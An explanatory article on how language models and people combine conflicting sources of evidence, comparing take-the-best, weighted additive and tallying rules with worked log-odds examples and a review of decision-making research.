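# How language models weigh several sources of evidence: compensatory and lexicographic strategies

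## What are compensatory and lexicographic strategies?

A language model might have to answer a yes/no question using four relevant reports in its prompt. The prompt also states how often each report's source is right: 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent of the time. If all four reports support the same answer, the model has little to decide. If the 90 percent source supports yes and the other three support no, the model has to resolve the disagreement somehow, whether or not anyone designed a method for doing so.

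Psychologists who study how people weigh evidence distinguish two broad types of strategy. Under a compensatory strategy, several weaker pieces of information can together outweigh a stronger one. Under a lexicographic strategy, the pieces are considered in order of importance, and the answer is the one favoured by the first piece that favours any, even if all the later pieces favour another. The name comes from dictionaries, where the first letter at which two words differ determines their order, regardless of the later letters.

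Language models encounter such disagreements mostly in two settings, retrieval-augmented generation and tool use. In retrieval-augmented generation, which *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) credits to a 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues, a search program finds documents related to the question and adds them to the model's prompt to help it answer. In tool use, the model calls an outside program, such as a calculator or a database, and the program's output is returned as text. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) lists other sources, including formal solvers, other AI agents and people who send corrections. Real documents seldom come with a percentage for how reliable they are, so a model usually has to estimate how good a source is before weighing it. In the panel of four, the percentages are given, so the model only has to weigh the sources.

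### Four sources and their weights

Each report in the panel is a cue, a piece of information that points to one answer with some probability of being right. That probability is the source's reliability, and it corresponds to what psychologists call a cue's validity.

Percentages are a poor scale for adding up evidence. A source that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss and should count for nothing, but on a percentage scale it would get more than half the weight of a source that is right 90 percent of the time. Log-odds avoid this problem. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which is zero at 50 percent and grows without limit as p approaches certainty. Independent pieces of evidence add on this scale because Bayes' rule multiplies odds, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The four sources, which are right 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent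 of the time, get weights of 2.20, 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. Going from 80 to 90 percent therefore adds almost twice as much weight as going from 60 to 70.

Hilbig and Moshagen (2014), in *Generalized outcome-based strategy classification*, asked people to choose the better of two fictitious products from the ratings of a panel of four experts with these same accuracies. *Centaur* (2024), which presents a language model trained to predict human choices, contains the same task written as a text prompt. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, used the data from the original experiment to test new theories of how people choose.

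### Three rules and two cases

Take-the-best is the lexicographic strategy that orders cues by validity. For a set of reports it runs as follows:

1. Rank the sources by reliability.
2. Look at the report of the best source not yet consulted.
3. If the report favours an answer, give that answer and stop. If it favours neither, go back to step 2.
4. If no report favours an answer, guess.

The weighted additive rule is compensatory:

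1. Give each source a weight, here its log-odds.
2. For each answer, add up the weights of the reports that favour it.
3. Give the answer with the larger sum, and guess if the sums are equal.

Tallying is compensatory too, and simpler, since all cues have equal weight:

1. Count the reports that favour each answer.
2. Give the answer with the higher count, and guess if the counts are equal.

In case A, the 90 percent source points to yes and the other three point to no. In case B, the 90 percent source points to yes, the 70 and 60 percent sources point to no, and the 80 percent source provides no evidence either way, perhaps because the search returned a page that doesn't address the question. The sums below use the unrounded weights.

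| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Sources for yes | 90 | 90 |
| Sources for no | 80, 70, 60 | 70, 60 |
| Take-the-best | yes | yes |
| Weighted additive rule | no (2.20 against 2.64) | yes (2.20 against 1.25) |
| Tallying | no (1 against 3) | no (1 against 2) |

Take-the-best stops at the 90 percent source in both cases, and tallying goes with the larger group in both. Only the weighted additive rule changes its answer, because the 80 percent source contributes more than half of the weight for no in case A. Without it, the two remaining sources don't outweigh the 90 percent source.

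Both cases are diagnostic items, meaning test cases on which different strategies give different answers. Take-the-best answers yes in both cases, the weighted additive rule answers no in case A and yes in case B, and tallying answers no in both. None of the three rules answers yes in case A and no in case B, so a model that consistently did so would be using some other strategy. When all four sources report, there are eight ways the other three can agree or disagree with the best one, and case A is the only one of the eight in which take-the-best and the weighted additive rule give different answers. In the other seven, a model's agreement with take-the-best is no evidence that it ignores the weaker sources, because the weighted additive rule gives the same answer.

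These rules describe behaviour, and whether one gives the right answer depends on the sources. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely before any report arrives, and that the sources make errors independently. The posterior, the probability of an answer after updating on the evidence with Bayes' rule, is then 61 percent for no in case A and 72 percent for yes in case B. The weighted additive rule gives the more probable answer in both cases, but take-the-best misses it in case A and tallying misses it in case B.

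Suppose instead that the three weaker sources all copied one web page. Psychologists and statisticians use the term "dependence" for the degree to which sources share their errors. Three copies provide only as much evidence as one report, and even a report that is 80 percent reliable cannot outweigh one that is 90 percent reliable. Take-the-best now gives the right answer in case A, and the weighted additive rule gives the wrong one if it counts the copies separately. So neither compensatory nor lexicographic strategies are better in every case.

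### Where one rule shades into another

The phrase "weighted additive" doesn't specify the weights, and the choice of weights can change the answer. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) weighted each cue by its raw validity in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, the article that introduced take-the-best. In case B, this gives 0.9 for yes and 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 for no, so the rule gives the answer no, as tallying does. Hilbig and Moshagen first subtract 0.5, the chance level, from each validity to avoid irrational predictions. The sums become 0.4 for yes and 0.3 for no, so the answer is yes, as with log-odds. Anyone who reports that a model "adds up the evidence" should therefore state which scale they used for the weights.

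Jagadish and colleagues found a formula that can give the answers of all three rules when one exponent is changed. Their system of language-model agents proposes theories of human choice, tests them in experiments and revises them. Its best theory for simple positive-or-negative ratings raises each validity to a power, with an exponent that differs from person to person, and adds up the results. On the panel, an exponent of 0 makes every weight 1, which is tallying. An exponent of 3 gives weights of 0.73, 0.51, 0.34 and 0.22, and the answers in cases A and B are no and yes, as they are under the weighted additive rule with log-odds. With an exponent of 6, the best source weighs 0.53 and the other three together only 0.43, so the answers match those of take-the-best.

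A rule that adds up the evidence can thus give the same answers as a rule that stops at the best source, provided each weight is larger than the sum of all the weights below it. Hogarth and Karelaia (2003), in *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies*, state this condition and call such weights non-compensatory. The panel's log-odds weights narrowly miss the condition, since 2.20 is less than 2.64, which makes case A possible.

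For a language model, then, the names of the strategies describe a pattern of answers without implying any particular steps inside the network. How much the model has read also matters little. Hilbig and Moshagen point out that people may look through all the available information and then use only a small part of it. Likewise, a model can process every word of four reports and still answer lexicographically.

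### Following a place in the prompt

A fourth possibility, which belongs to neither family, is that a model may give the answer of whichever report comes first, comes last, or stands out most because it is long, emphatic or in capitals. This can look like a strategy for weighing evidence, since it too picks one report and disregards the others. Shuffling the reports in the prompt shows the difference. The same four reports from the same sources support the same conclusion in any order, so a change in the answer when the order changes, called an order effect, must depend on something other than the evidence.

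In *When Evidence Conflicts*, for example, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six open-weight language models 920 yes/no health questions, each with one web document supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. Reversing the order of the two documents changed between 11.4 and 25.2 percent of the answers, depending on the model. A rule that uses only the documents' content and sources could not produce those changes.

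Time is a legitimate reason to prefer one source over another, but it is easy to confuse with position in the text. If one report describes where a parcel was at noon and another where it was at two o'clock, the later observation should take priority for a question about the afternoon, wherever it appears on the page. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, therefore vary the time of the event and the order of the text separately. Position can also carry information when someone has chosen the order, as when a search engine lists its most trustworthy results first. Trustworthiness then justifies preferring the top result, so a model that still prefers it when the results are no longer sorted this way is making a mistake.

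Sorted lists also make experimental results harder to interpret. The prompt in *Centaur* lists the expert ratings in descending order of validity. A model that simply goes by the first rating on which the products differ would therefore give the same answers as take-the-best without using the validities.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

Gigerenzer and Goldstein studied questions such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants, using facts about the cities as cues. One cue is whether a city has a football team in the top league. When only one of the two cities has such a team, the cue "discriminates", and the city with the team is larger in 87 percent of these pairs. The cue therefore has a validity of 0.87, and it discriminates in 30 percent of all pairs. Being the national capital has a validity of 1.00 but discriminates in only 2 percent of pairs. Sources can also be accurate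 but seldom useful, since a highly reliable database that rarely covers the question at hand will seldom help answer it. Take-the-best skips a cue that does not discriminate, as it would skip the 80 percent source in case B if that source were ranked first.

They called the rule noncompensatory because no combination of other cues can override the best cue that discriminates. They meant it for inference from memory, where recalling each further fact takes time and effort. The original procedure begins with a recognition step, in which a person who has heard of only one of the two cities picks that one. Neither point fully applies to a model that has all its reports in the prompt, whose task is closer to what they called inference from givens.

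The contrast between compensatory and noncompensatory strategies is older and developed in research on preferences. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) describe a weighted additive rule, an equal-weight rule that corresponds to tallying, and a lexicographic rule from a 1969 paper by Amos Tversky. They asked how people trade accuracy against effort, and measured effort by counting elementary steps such as reading a value or comparing two values. Their later book, *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), develops the same idea.

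When people choose between options according to their own preferences, they decide how much each attribute matters, and nobody else can say their weights are wrong. The Psychonomic Society's *Weighting or besting?* gives the example of an organiser choosing between two conference hotels on four attributes with weights of 10, 6, 3 and 1. The hotels tie on the price of the package, which has the largest weight. Hotel B has better meeting rooms, the next most important attribute, so take-the-best chooses it without considering the rest. Hotel A is better on the two remaining attributes, and its weighted sum is 8 points higher. When the evidence consists of reports about a matter of fact, the correct weights depend on how often each source is right, so a person or a model can get them wrong. Research on people covers both kinds of task, and in the four-expert experiment most participants' choices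 fitted a weighted additive pattern best.

### Why the difference matters to someone relying on the answer

An answer of "no" in case A doesn't show whether the model weighed the sources, counted them or followed the last one on the page, but these strategies carry different risks. If the model follows its best source, an error in that source passes into the answer, however many lesser sources contradict it. If it counts sources, anyone who can get several weak pages into the search results can override a good one. If it follows position, the answer depends partly on how the documents are sorted, often by software that wasn't designed to influence answers.

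Asking the model which source it trusts is a weak check. Zhang and colleagues gave 13 models pairs of conflicting sources, one that had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and one that had been right in four. They asked in separate requests which source had the better record and which answer the evidence supported, then swapped the two records. Qwen3.8-27B, a model from Alibaba, identified the better source 99.5 percent of the time, yet the swap moved its choices by 0.0 percentage points. The swap moved choices by 100 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which identified the better source every time.

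## When should sources be added up, and when is the best one enough?

If the sources make their errors independently and their reliabilities are known, the reports should be added up in log-odds, following Bayes' rule. The best source should decide alone only if its weight exceeds the combined weight of the others. Most of the dispute in the literature is about cases where someone has to estimate the reliabilities from a short record.

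### Why independent reports add in log-odds

Suppose a source with reliability r reports yes. It had a probability of r of doing so if the true answer is yes, and a probability of 1−r if the true answer is no. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of yes by the ratio of the two, r/(1−r). A report of no divides the odds by the same number. With several sources the factors multiply, so long as the sources are conditionally independent, which means that for a given true answer an error by one source makes an error by another neither more nor less likely:

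posterior odds of yes = prior odds × (product of r/(1−r) over the sources reporting yes) ÷ (product of r/(1−r) over the sources reporting no)

Logarithms turn the products into sums, so each report adds ln(r/(1−r)) to its own side.

In case A, the 90 percent source contributes a factor of 9 for yes. The other three contribute factors of 4, 2.33 and 1.5 for no, which multiply to 14. With even prior odds, no leads 14 to 9, so its posterior probability is 14/23, or 0.61. Case B lacks the 80 percent source, which contributed the factor of 4, so yes leads 9 to 3.5 and its posterior probability is 0.72.

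Nitzan and Paroush proved in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (1984) that no other way of turning such reports into an answer has a higher expected payoff. Their theorem extends earlier work, including *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Its weighted vote has two further terms. One is the prior log-odds, which count like the report of an extra source. If yes had a prior probability of 70 percent in case A, it would gain 0.85 and win by 3.04 to 2.64. The other term reflects the stakes. If the question is whether two drugs interact dangerously, and missing a true yes is twice as bad as missing a true no, yes gains ln 2, or 0.69. That makes yes the better answer in case A even though it is probably false.

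The theorem assumes that a source is equally reliable whichever answer is true, but many real sources are not. The derivation still works for such a source, but it needs one weight for yes and another for no. For example, a database of drug interactions might list 60 percent of the real interactions and wrongly list 2 percent of the harmless combinations. A yes from it has a weight of ln(0.60/0.02) = 3.40, and a no has a weight of only ln(0.98/0.40) = 0.90. A missing report, like the irrelevant page in case B, adds nothing if the report was equally likely to be missing under both answers.

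On the panel of four, weighting and adding up all the sources is only slightly more accurate than following the best one. If all four sources report on every question, take-the-best is right 90 percent of the time, because it always follows the 90 percent source. The weighted additive rule is right 91.2 percent of the time, and it departs from take-the-best only in the pattern of case A, which comes up on 5.5 percent of questions. Tallying, with ties broken at random, is right 85 percent of the time, so giving every source the same weight lowers accuracy more here than ignoring three of the four.

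The scale of the weights matters too. Using raw accuracies as weights gives the wrong answer in case B because even a source that guesses at random gets a weight of 0.5, which favours whichever side has more sources. Subtracting 0.5 from each accuracy corrects this but still undervalues sources that are close to certain. A 99 percent source opposed by three 70 percent sources would lose by 0.49 to 0.60, although its answer has a posterior probability of 0.89.

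### When the best source is enough

Take-the-best always agrees with the weighted additive rule when the weights are non-compensatory, meaning that each is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones. Hogarth and Karelaia credit this condition, and the proof that take-the-best is then optimal, to Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage. The proof works because when take-the-best stops, the remaining reports cannot add up to enough to reverse its answer.

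Sources that are right 97, 85, 70 and 60 percent of the time meet the condition:

| Reliability | Weight in log-odds | Sum of the smaller weights |
|---|---|---|
| 97 percent | 3.48 | 2.99 |
| 85 percent | 1.73 | 1.25 |
| 70 percent | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| 60 percent | 0.41 | none |

Even if the other three sources all contradict the 97 percent source, its answer has a posterior of 0.62, so a model that did the full sum would choose the same answer. The lower rows matter when the best source provides no evidence and the next one has to outweigh the rest. The original panel fails the condition only in its top row. If its best source were right more than 93.3 percent of the time, take-the-best would also give the right answer in case A.

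The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of sources grows. Six independent sources that are each right 60 percent of the time outweigh one that is right 90 percent of the time when the six agree, because their odds of 1.5 to 1 multiply to 11.4 to 1, while the better source's odds are 9 to 1. Berend and Sapir (2006), in *Range of Asymptotic Behaviour of the Optimality Probability*, reproduce a simulation by Nitzan and Paroush that drew reliabilities at random between 50 and 100 percent. Following the best source alone was optimal for 67.5 percent of panels of three, 37.3 percent of panels of four and 19.9 percent of panels of five. Simple majority was optimal for only 2.2 percent of panels of five.

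These percentages count only the panels on which a rule gives the more probable answer for every combination of reports. A rule can fail that test and still rarely be wrong, as take-the-best does on the 90, 80, 70 and 60 panel. The percentages also depend on how the reliabilities are distributed. Berend and Sapir prove that for some distributions, the share of panels on which the best source suffices approaches 100 percent as the panel grows. Still, a model that has retrieved twenty independent pages of middling quality would usually be wrong to rely on the best one alone. This conclusion doesn't carry over to pages that copy each other, because their weights need a correction for dependence.

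### Numerical estimates

When the answer to a question is a quantity, sources differ in how far off they tend to be. The standard way to combine their estimates is inverse-variance weighting, which weights each estimate by 1 divided by the variance of its error. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, this gives the weighted average with the smallest expected squared error. Bayes' rule leads to the same weights if the errors also follow a normal distribution and nothing else is known about the quantity.

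Suppose one source puts a town's population at 100,000 with a standard error of 2,000, and another puts it at 110,000 with a standard error of 4,000. With populations measured in thousands, the variances are 4 and 16, so weighting by inverse variance gives the sources 80 and 20 percent of the weight. The combined estimate is 102,000 with a standard error of about 1,800, slightly better than the first source alone. A plain average gives 105,000 with a standard error of about 2,200, which is worse than using the first source alone. With two independent sources, plain averaging beats the better one only if the weaker one's variance is less than three times as large.

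The condition for take-the-best has no equivalent for numerical answers, because every independent source should move a numerical answer a little. A yes/no answer changes only when the weighted sum of the sources crosses zero, so a source with a small weight often has no effect on it.

Weighted averaging depends on both figures being noisy measurements of the same thing. If the second source had given 150,000, the two estimates would be about 11 standard errors apart, and the weighted average of 110,000 would match neither. One of them would probably refer to another year or to the whole metropolitan area, and finding out which one answers the question would be more useful than averaging them.

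### When the weights have to be learned

The analysis so far treats the reliabilities as known. Suppose a source has been right in seven of eight earlier reports. A 95 percent confidence interval for its reliability runs from 47 percent to 99.7 percent, so its proper weight could be anywhere from slightly negative to above 5. A source that had been right all eight times would get an infinite weight if its reliability were estimated as 100 percent. Weights can therefore look precise but be badly wrong, and a rule that ignores them may predict better.

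Gigerenzer and Brighton's *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) recounts how, in the 1970s, Robyn Dawes and other psychologists compared multiple regression, which estimates the best weight for each cue from past cases, with models that gave all cues equal or even random weights. The simpler models predicted almost as well as regression and sometimes better. When Dawes presented the results at conferences, distinguished colleagues told him they were impossible.

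Those early comparisons put regression at a slight disadvantage, because it had to predict new cases while the equal-weight models did not. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in 1999 by testing both kinds of model on new cases in 20 data sets, with tasks such as judging which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Regression fitted the known cases better than tallying or take-the-best, but both simple rules predicted new ones more accurately on average. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues per decision, while regression and tallying used 7.7. Before the results were known, experienced decision theorists had told the researchers they expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

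Gigerenzer and Brighton call such results less-is-more effects and explain them by overfitting. A flexible method also fits the accidents of its training sample, while a rigid method makes systematic errors but varies less from sample to sample. With few examples, the variation adds more error than the rigidity does. They therefore judge a strategy by its ecological rationality, meaning how well it suits the environment where it is used. Work by Einhorn and Hogarth in 1975 suggested that tallying works well when the cues explain at most half of the variation in the outcome, there are ten or fewer cases for each cue, and the cues correlate with one another.

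The size of the advantage depends a good deal on the data. In *Learning From Small Samples*, Şimşek and Buckmann (2015) varied the number of training examples on 63 data sets. Tallying was generally the most accurate method with very few examples. With half of the objects in each data set available for training, logistic regression was right 74.7 percent of the time, take-the-best 74.3 percent, a single cue chosen in training 73.4 percent and tallying 72.5 percent. The order had largely reversed, but the methods differed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

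### Why simple rules lose so little

Hogarth and Karelaia examine how the answer depends on the environment. With three yes/no cues, an option can have eight different profiles, which form 28 pairs. In 19 of these pairs, one option is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one, so any sensible rule chooses it. Take-the-best gets all 28 right if the true weights meet Martignon and Hoffrage's condition, and 27 if they do not. In the second case, tallying makes no errors but leaves six pairs tied, to be settled by guessing, while a hybrid that tallies first and uses take-the-best to break ties gets all 28 right.

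That hybrid also does well on the panel of four. When all the sources report, it gives the same answer as the weighted additive rule, using no numbers beyond the order of the sources. It fails in case B, where one source is missing and the count is two against one. Hogarth and Karelaia report that when the relation between cues and outcomes is noisy, take-the-best does not do much better than a rule that chooses the option that is better all round, if there is one, and otherwise guesses. Some of the success of simple rules in real data comes from easy pairs, where one option is better all round.

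Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, fitted linear models to 51 real-world data sets on subjects from biology to sport. On average, only 17 percent of a data set's models with yes/no cues had weights that met the condition, and in 32 of the data sets fewer than 1 percent did. Yet in the median data set, the first cue that distinguished the options gave the same decision as the full weighted sum in 96 percent of comparisons with yes/no cues and 85 percent with numerical cues.

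The two findings are consistent because the order of the weights often determines the answer, whatever their exact size. If we keep a running count of the sources for each answer, from the most to the least reliable, and one answer never falls behind and is ahead at some point, it wins under any weights that decrease in that order. With the 90 and 70 percent sources for yes and the 80 and 60 percent sources for no, the count runs 1–0, 1–1, 2–1, 2–2, so yes wins. Şimşek calls this cumulative dominance and found it, or an exact tie, in 89 percent of comparisons in the median data set with yes/no cues. On the panel of four, it determines the answer in six of the eight patterns of agreement with the best source.

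If the rules usually agree, take-the-best loses little accuracy over a whole environment. It can still be wrong in the few cases where they differ, and a user who asks a model to resolve a conflict between sources may well have one of those cases.

### Turning the weights down instead of off

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, accept that simple rules can beat regression but dispute the usual explanation. They think the rules succeed because they contain good assumptions about the environment, and that ignoring information is an unnecessarily blunt way to apply those assumptions.

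Parpart and colleagues derive tallying from ridge regression. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared prediction error, and ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This penalty is equivalent to a prior under which the weights are probably near zero. They also fix in advance whether each cue counts for or against an answer. As the prior gets stronger, the weights shrink towards zero and their relative sizes become more equal. Only the relative sizes matter in a choice between two options, so in the limit of an infinitely strong prior the model counts cues. With a very weak prior it behaves like ordinary regression. They prove that take-the-best is also the limit of a Bayesian model under an infinitely strong prior.

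They then tested models ranging from tallying to regression on the 20 data sets from 1999. Models with a prior of intermediate strength predicted best in every data set and at every training size. Ordinary regression also beat tallying in these tests, because it no longer risked learning the wrong direction for a cue. The amount of training data also matters. In predicting house prices, take-the-best beat ordinary regression with 20 training cases but lost to it with 100.

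The less-is-more results still stand as comparisons with ordinary regression, but they no longer support discarding evidence as a policy in itself.

The reply is limited because more information is guaranteed to help only if the prior matches the environment, and someone has to choose the prior's strength. When the reliabilities are stated, as they are for the panel of four, a model doesn't have to learn them, so the less-is-more argument gives no reason to ignore the weaker sources.

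A mild prior is easy to apply to a source's record, and it keeps a perfect record from getting infinite weight. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) studied panels of AI models that judge which of two responses is better. A judge with c correct verdicts out of n got a weight of ln((c+1)/(n−c+1)). With this formula, a judge that is right eight times out of eight has a weight of 2.20, the same as a source known to be right 90 percent of the time. Seven out of eight gives 1.39, and four out of eight gives zero. When Li used labelled examples to correct the panel's probabilities, keeping only the five best judges made the prediction loss 19 to 123 percent higher than keeping them all, depending on the benchmark. Without that correction, dropping weak judges could improve raw accuracy.

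When there is no record of how often each source has been right, agreement between sources can help estimate their reliability, because a reliable source agrees with other independent sources more often than an unreliable one does. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, used agreement to estimate the reliabilities of nine small language models without an answer key. Combining the models' answers with weights based on these estimates gave the right answer to 76.9 percent of 1,560 questions, 2.0 points more than the best single model. Equal weights scored 5.5 points lower than the weighted combination, which was also worse than the best single model. The method assumes that the models err independently, since sources that copy one another also agree when they are wrong.

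## What do people do when cues disagree?

People use both compensatory and lexicographic strategies, and the mix depends largely on how hard the cues are to obtain and combine. Most people combine the cues when there are only a few and they are free and visible. Take-the-best, a lexicographic strategy, becomes common when people have to pay for each cue, recall it from memory or consider many cues. Individuals also differ a good deal within the same task, so there is no single human strategy to compare a language model with.

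### Paying for each cue

Bröder (2000), in *Assessing the empirical validity of the "Take-The-Best" heuristic*, asked people to predict which of two fictional companies' shares would be more profitable. Participants could first buy up to four yes/no cues, such as whether each company was well established. Take-the-best fitted the choices of about 65 percent of participants when cues were expensive, but only about 15 percent when cues were cheap or free. The design favoured take-the-best, because Bröder told participants how valid each cue was and let them buy cues only in order of validity.

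Newell and Shanks (2003), in *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?*, let people buy cues about shares in any order and recorded each purchase. Someone who strictly follows take-the-best stops buying after finding a cue that favours one share. In the first experiment each cue cost 1 penny, and a correct prediction earned 5 pence for half of the 16 participants and 10 pence for the others. The 5-pence group kept buying after finding such a cue on 15 percent of trials, and the 10-pence group on 64 percent. Yet only one person followed take-the-best throughout. Most of the others had not worked out which cues were most useful, understandably, since the validities were close (0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.69) and they had only 60 practice trials.

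Newell and Shanks's third experiment was the most favourable to take-the-best. They told 24 people the order of the cues and removed chance from the outcomes, so the share with more evidence in its favour always won. They report that 75 percent adhered to take-the-best, but this figure covers only the 16 people who ranked and bought the cues in the right order. It also includes one person who, on 86 percent of trials, guessed without buying any cues.

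The figure is lower for the diagnostic items, eight pairs of shares for which take-the-best gives the wrong answer. One pair has the same pattern as case A, with the best cue opposed by the other three. Eleven of the 24 participants (46 percent) chose the wrong share in all eight pairs. When they saw the same pairs on paper, with every cue visible and free, only two did.

The eleven answered those eight pairs incorrectly, but take-the-best was still the more profitable strategy. Buying every cue on all 120 trials would have cost £2.72 more and earned only 40 pence more in correct answers. When the task was done on paper, the cues were free, so saving money could no longer justify the errors. Yet the 24 participants still chose the wrong share in about four of the eight pairs on average, down from six and a half on the computer.

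People more often gather too much information than too little. In *Challenging some common beliefs*, Bröder and Newell (2008) review experiments from their own laboratories. In one, 38 percent of participants kept paying for a cue that was objectively useless. Bröder and Newell suspect that people feel safer using all the information and have to learn that they can ignore some of it.

### Cues in plain view

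Some people use take-the-best or another noncompensatory strategy even when all the cues are on the screen. In *Strategy selection in decisions from givens*, Pachur (2022) reviewed experiments of this kind and found that the share of people using a noncompensatory strategy ranged from 0 to 81 percent. The studies with low shares mostly showed few cues and used one pair of symbols throughout to mark good and bad values.

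To test whether these features mattered, Pachur asked 80 people to pick the more valuable of two diamonds. They saw either four or eight attributes, with the importance of each printed beside it. With four attributes, 35 of 40 people used a compensatory strategy. With eight attributes that each had their own pair of symbols, 12 of 20 used take-the-best and 7 used a compensatory strategy. The number of attributes clearly affected which strategy people used, but the choice of symbols had no reliable effect.

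Pachur's explanation is that people can take in about four objects at a glance but have to count larger numbers. The error rates and decision times fit this account. Among people using a compensatory strategy, the median estimated rate of errors in applying it rose from 8 percent with four attributes to 19 percent with eight, and their decisions took more than three times as long. People using take-the-best applied their rule about as accurately and quickly with eight attributes as with four.

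People can weigh a few cues very quickly. In *Fast and effective*, Brusovansky and colleagues (2018) gave 26 people 600 choices each between two job candidates, described on three to five dimensions with stated importance weights. A time limit was meant to force intuitive decisions. Participants took about 1.5 seconds per choice and were right about 86 percent of the time. The weighted additive rule best described 59 percent of them, take-the-best 29 percent, and equal weights the remaining 12 percent. Those who used the weighted additive rule were more accurate than the rest and no slower.

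In a 2003 experiment by Bröder and Schiffer that Pachur describes, 44 percent of people used take-the-best when they had to remember the cues, compared with 20 percent when they could read them on the screen.

People's strategies also depend on what they know about the cues. In *Implicit Task Structure Guides Multi-Attribute Decision Making in Naturalistic Contexts*, Kara, Jagadish and colleagues gave 123 people everyday problems written by a language model. When participants knew only which cue mattered more, a single-cue rule best described their choices. When they knew only whether each cue counted for or against an option, equal weighting best described them. Both strategies were reasonable given this limited information, since knowing how cues rank doesn't tell people how much weight to give each one, and knowing only their directions gives no reason to weight them unequally.

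### Learning which strategy pays

Bröder and colleagues also varied how much each strategy earned while keeping the price of a cue the same. Bröder and Newell report a correlation of 0.83 across 11 experimental conditions between the relative payoff of take-the-best and the share of people using it. Most people adopted the better strategy, but a significant minority in every condition did not.

Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, explain this adjustment as learning from rewards. In their experiments, people chose repeatedly between investments and found out how they had done. When one attribute determined the better investment, people moved towards take-the-best within minutes, and when the attributes had to be combined, they moved towards a compensatory strategy. In the theory, each strategy has an expectancy, a running score of how well it has paid. The chance of using a strategy is its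 share of the total:

probability of using strategy i = expectancy of i ÷ sum of all expectancies

Each payoff adds to the expectancy of the strategy that produced it. Suppose two strategies start at 5 points each. Ten successes worth one point each lift one of them to 15, so its chance of use rises from 50 to 75 percent. If the other strategy already had 85 points, the same ten successes would raise that chance only from 6 to 15 percent.

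The theory therefore predicts that people adapt quickly to a new task and slowly to a change in a familiar one. Bröder and Schiffer found this pattern in 2006. When they changed the payoffs after 80 trials, most participants kept their old strategy even though it was no longer profitable, and a hint about the change barely helped. Rieskamp (2008) applied the theory to these data in *The importance of learning when making inferences* and found that it could explain the slow adaptation.

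Choosing a strategy may take more mental effort than carrying it out. In one experiment that Bröder and Newell describe, take-the-best earned slightly more, and 60 percent of participants used it, compared with only 26 percent of those who also had to count the nines in a stream of digits. If people used take-the-best to save effort, counting should have made them use it more. Bröder and Newell conclude that the counting interfered with noticing which strategy earned more. They limit this conclusion to small problems with visible cues, because a similar distraction increased the use of take-the-best when people had to recall the cues from memory.

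### Separate strategies or one adjustable process

Gigerenzer and his colleagues describe the mind as having an "adaptive toolbox" of separate strategies from which people choose one to suit the task. The experiments above fit this account, but they also fit a single process with a setting that differs between people and tasks.

Lee and Cummins proposed in *Evidence accumulation in decision making* (2004) that a person looks at cues from the most to the least valid and keeps a running total of the evidence in log-odds. The person stops searching once the total reaches a threshold in favour of either answer. If the cues run out first, the person chooses the answer that the total favours.

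In case A, the 90 percent source takes the total to 2.20 in favour of yes. Someone with a threshold of 2 stops there and answers yes, as take-the-best does. Someone with a threshold of 3 reads on, and the total falls to 0.81, then −0.04, then −0.44, so they answer no. A low threshold gives the same result as take-the-best, and a high one gives the same result as the full sum. At thresholds in between, the model matches neither strategy, because how far a person searches depends on how strong the first source is. With a threshold of 1, for example, a person stops if the first source is 90 or 80 percent reliable but continues if it is 70 percent reliable.

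Newell, Collins and Lee (2007), in *Adjusting the Spanner*, tested the idea on 47 students who had learned to recognise members of a fictional secret society by their clothes. On pairs where the two strategies gave different answers, 12 students consistently followed take-the-best, 8 consistently used all the cues, 9 switched strategy when the format changed between text and pictures, and 18 showed no consistent pattern. Take-the-best alone accounted for 53 percent of all decisions. A threshold model that allowed for differences between people and formats accounted for 87 percent and also scored better on a measure that penalises complexity.

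That result is good evidence that people differ, but weak evidence that they use a threshold. On these pairs, a low threshold gives the same choices as take-the-best and a high one gives the same choices as the full sum, so a toolbox of those two strategies could also fit the data. Bröder and Newell concede that an apparent switch in strategy can always be redescribed as a shift in threshold, and vice versa.

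Glöckner and Betsch proposed an alternative in 2008, parallel constraint satisfaction, in which people process all the cues together instead of one at a time. The model is a network with a node for each cue and each option. Cues activate the options they favour, the options inhibit each other, and activation also flows back from the options to the cues. Once the network settles into a stable state, the more active option is the choice. The time the network takes to settle predicts how long the decision takes, and the difference in activation between the options predicts the person's confidence.

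Because of the backward flow, if "no" gains the lead in case A, the three sources for "no" should come to seem more trustworthy and the 90 percent source less so. Under take-the-best, by contrast, the perceived validity of a cue stays fixed during a decision. Glöckner, Betsch and Schindler (2008) found such changes in perceived validity in *Coherence Shifts in Probabilistic Inference Tasks*.

*Processing of recognition information and additional cues* (Glöckner and Bröder, 2011) compared the network with take-the-best on a task about city sizes, using choices, response times and confidence together. The network best explained the data from 77.5 percent of participants, and take-the-best did so for 15 percent. But all the cues were in view, which suits a parallel process. When people have to search for cues, the evidence for take-the-best is stronger. In *Verbal Reports Reveal Strategies in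 Multiple-Cue Probabilistic Inference*, participants thought aloud as they decided, and their words, searches and choices all indicated that many of them used take-the-best.

People whose choices fit take-the-best may still process the other cues. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Heuristic Decision Making* (Dummel, 2016) focuses on whether they do, and in an article with Rummel and Voss, Dummel found that they do. Pachur notes that the additional information seems to affect how quickly people respond and how confident they are.

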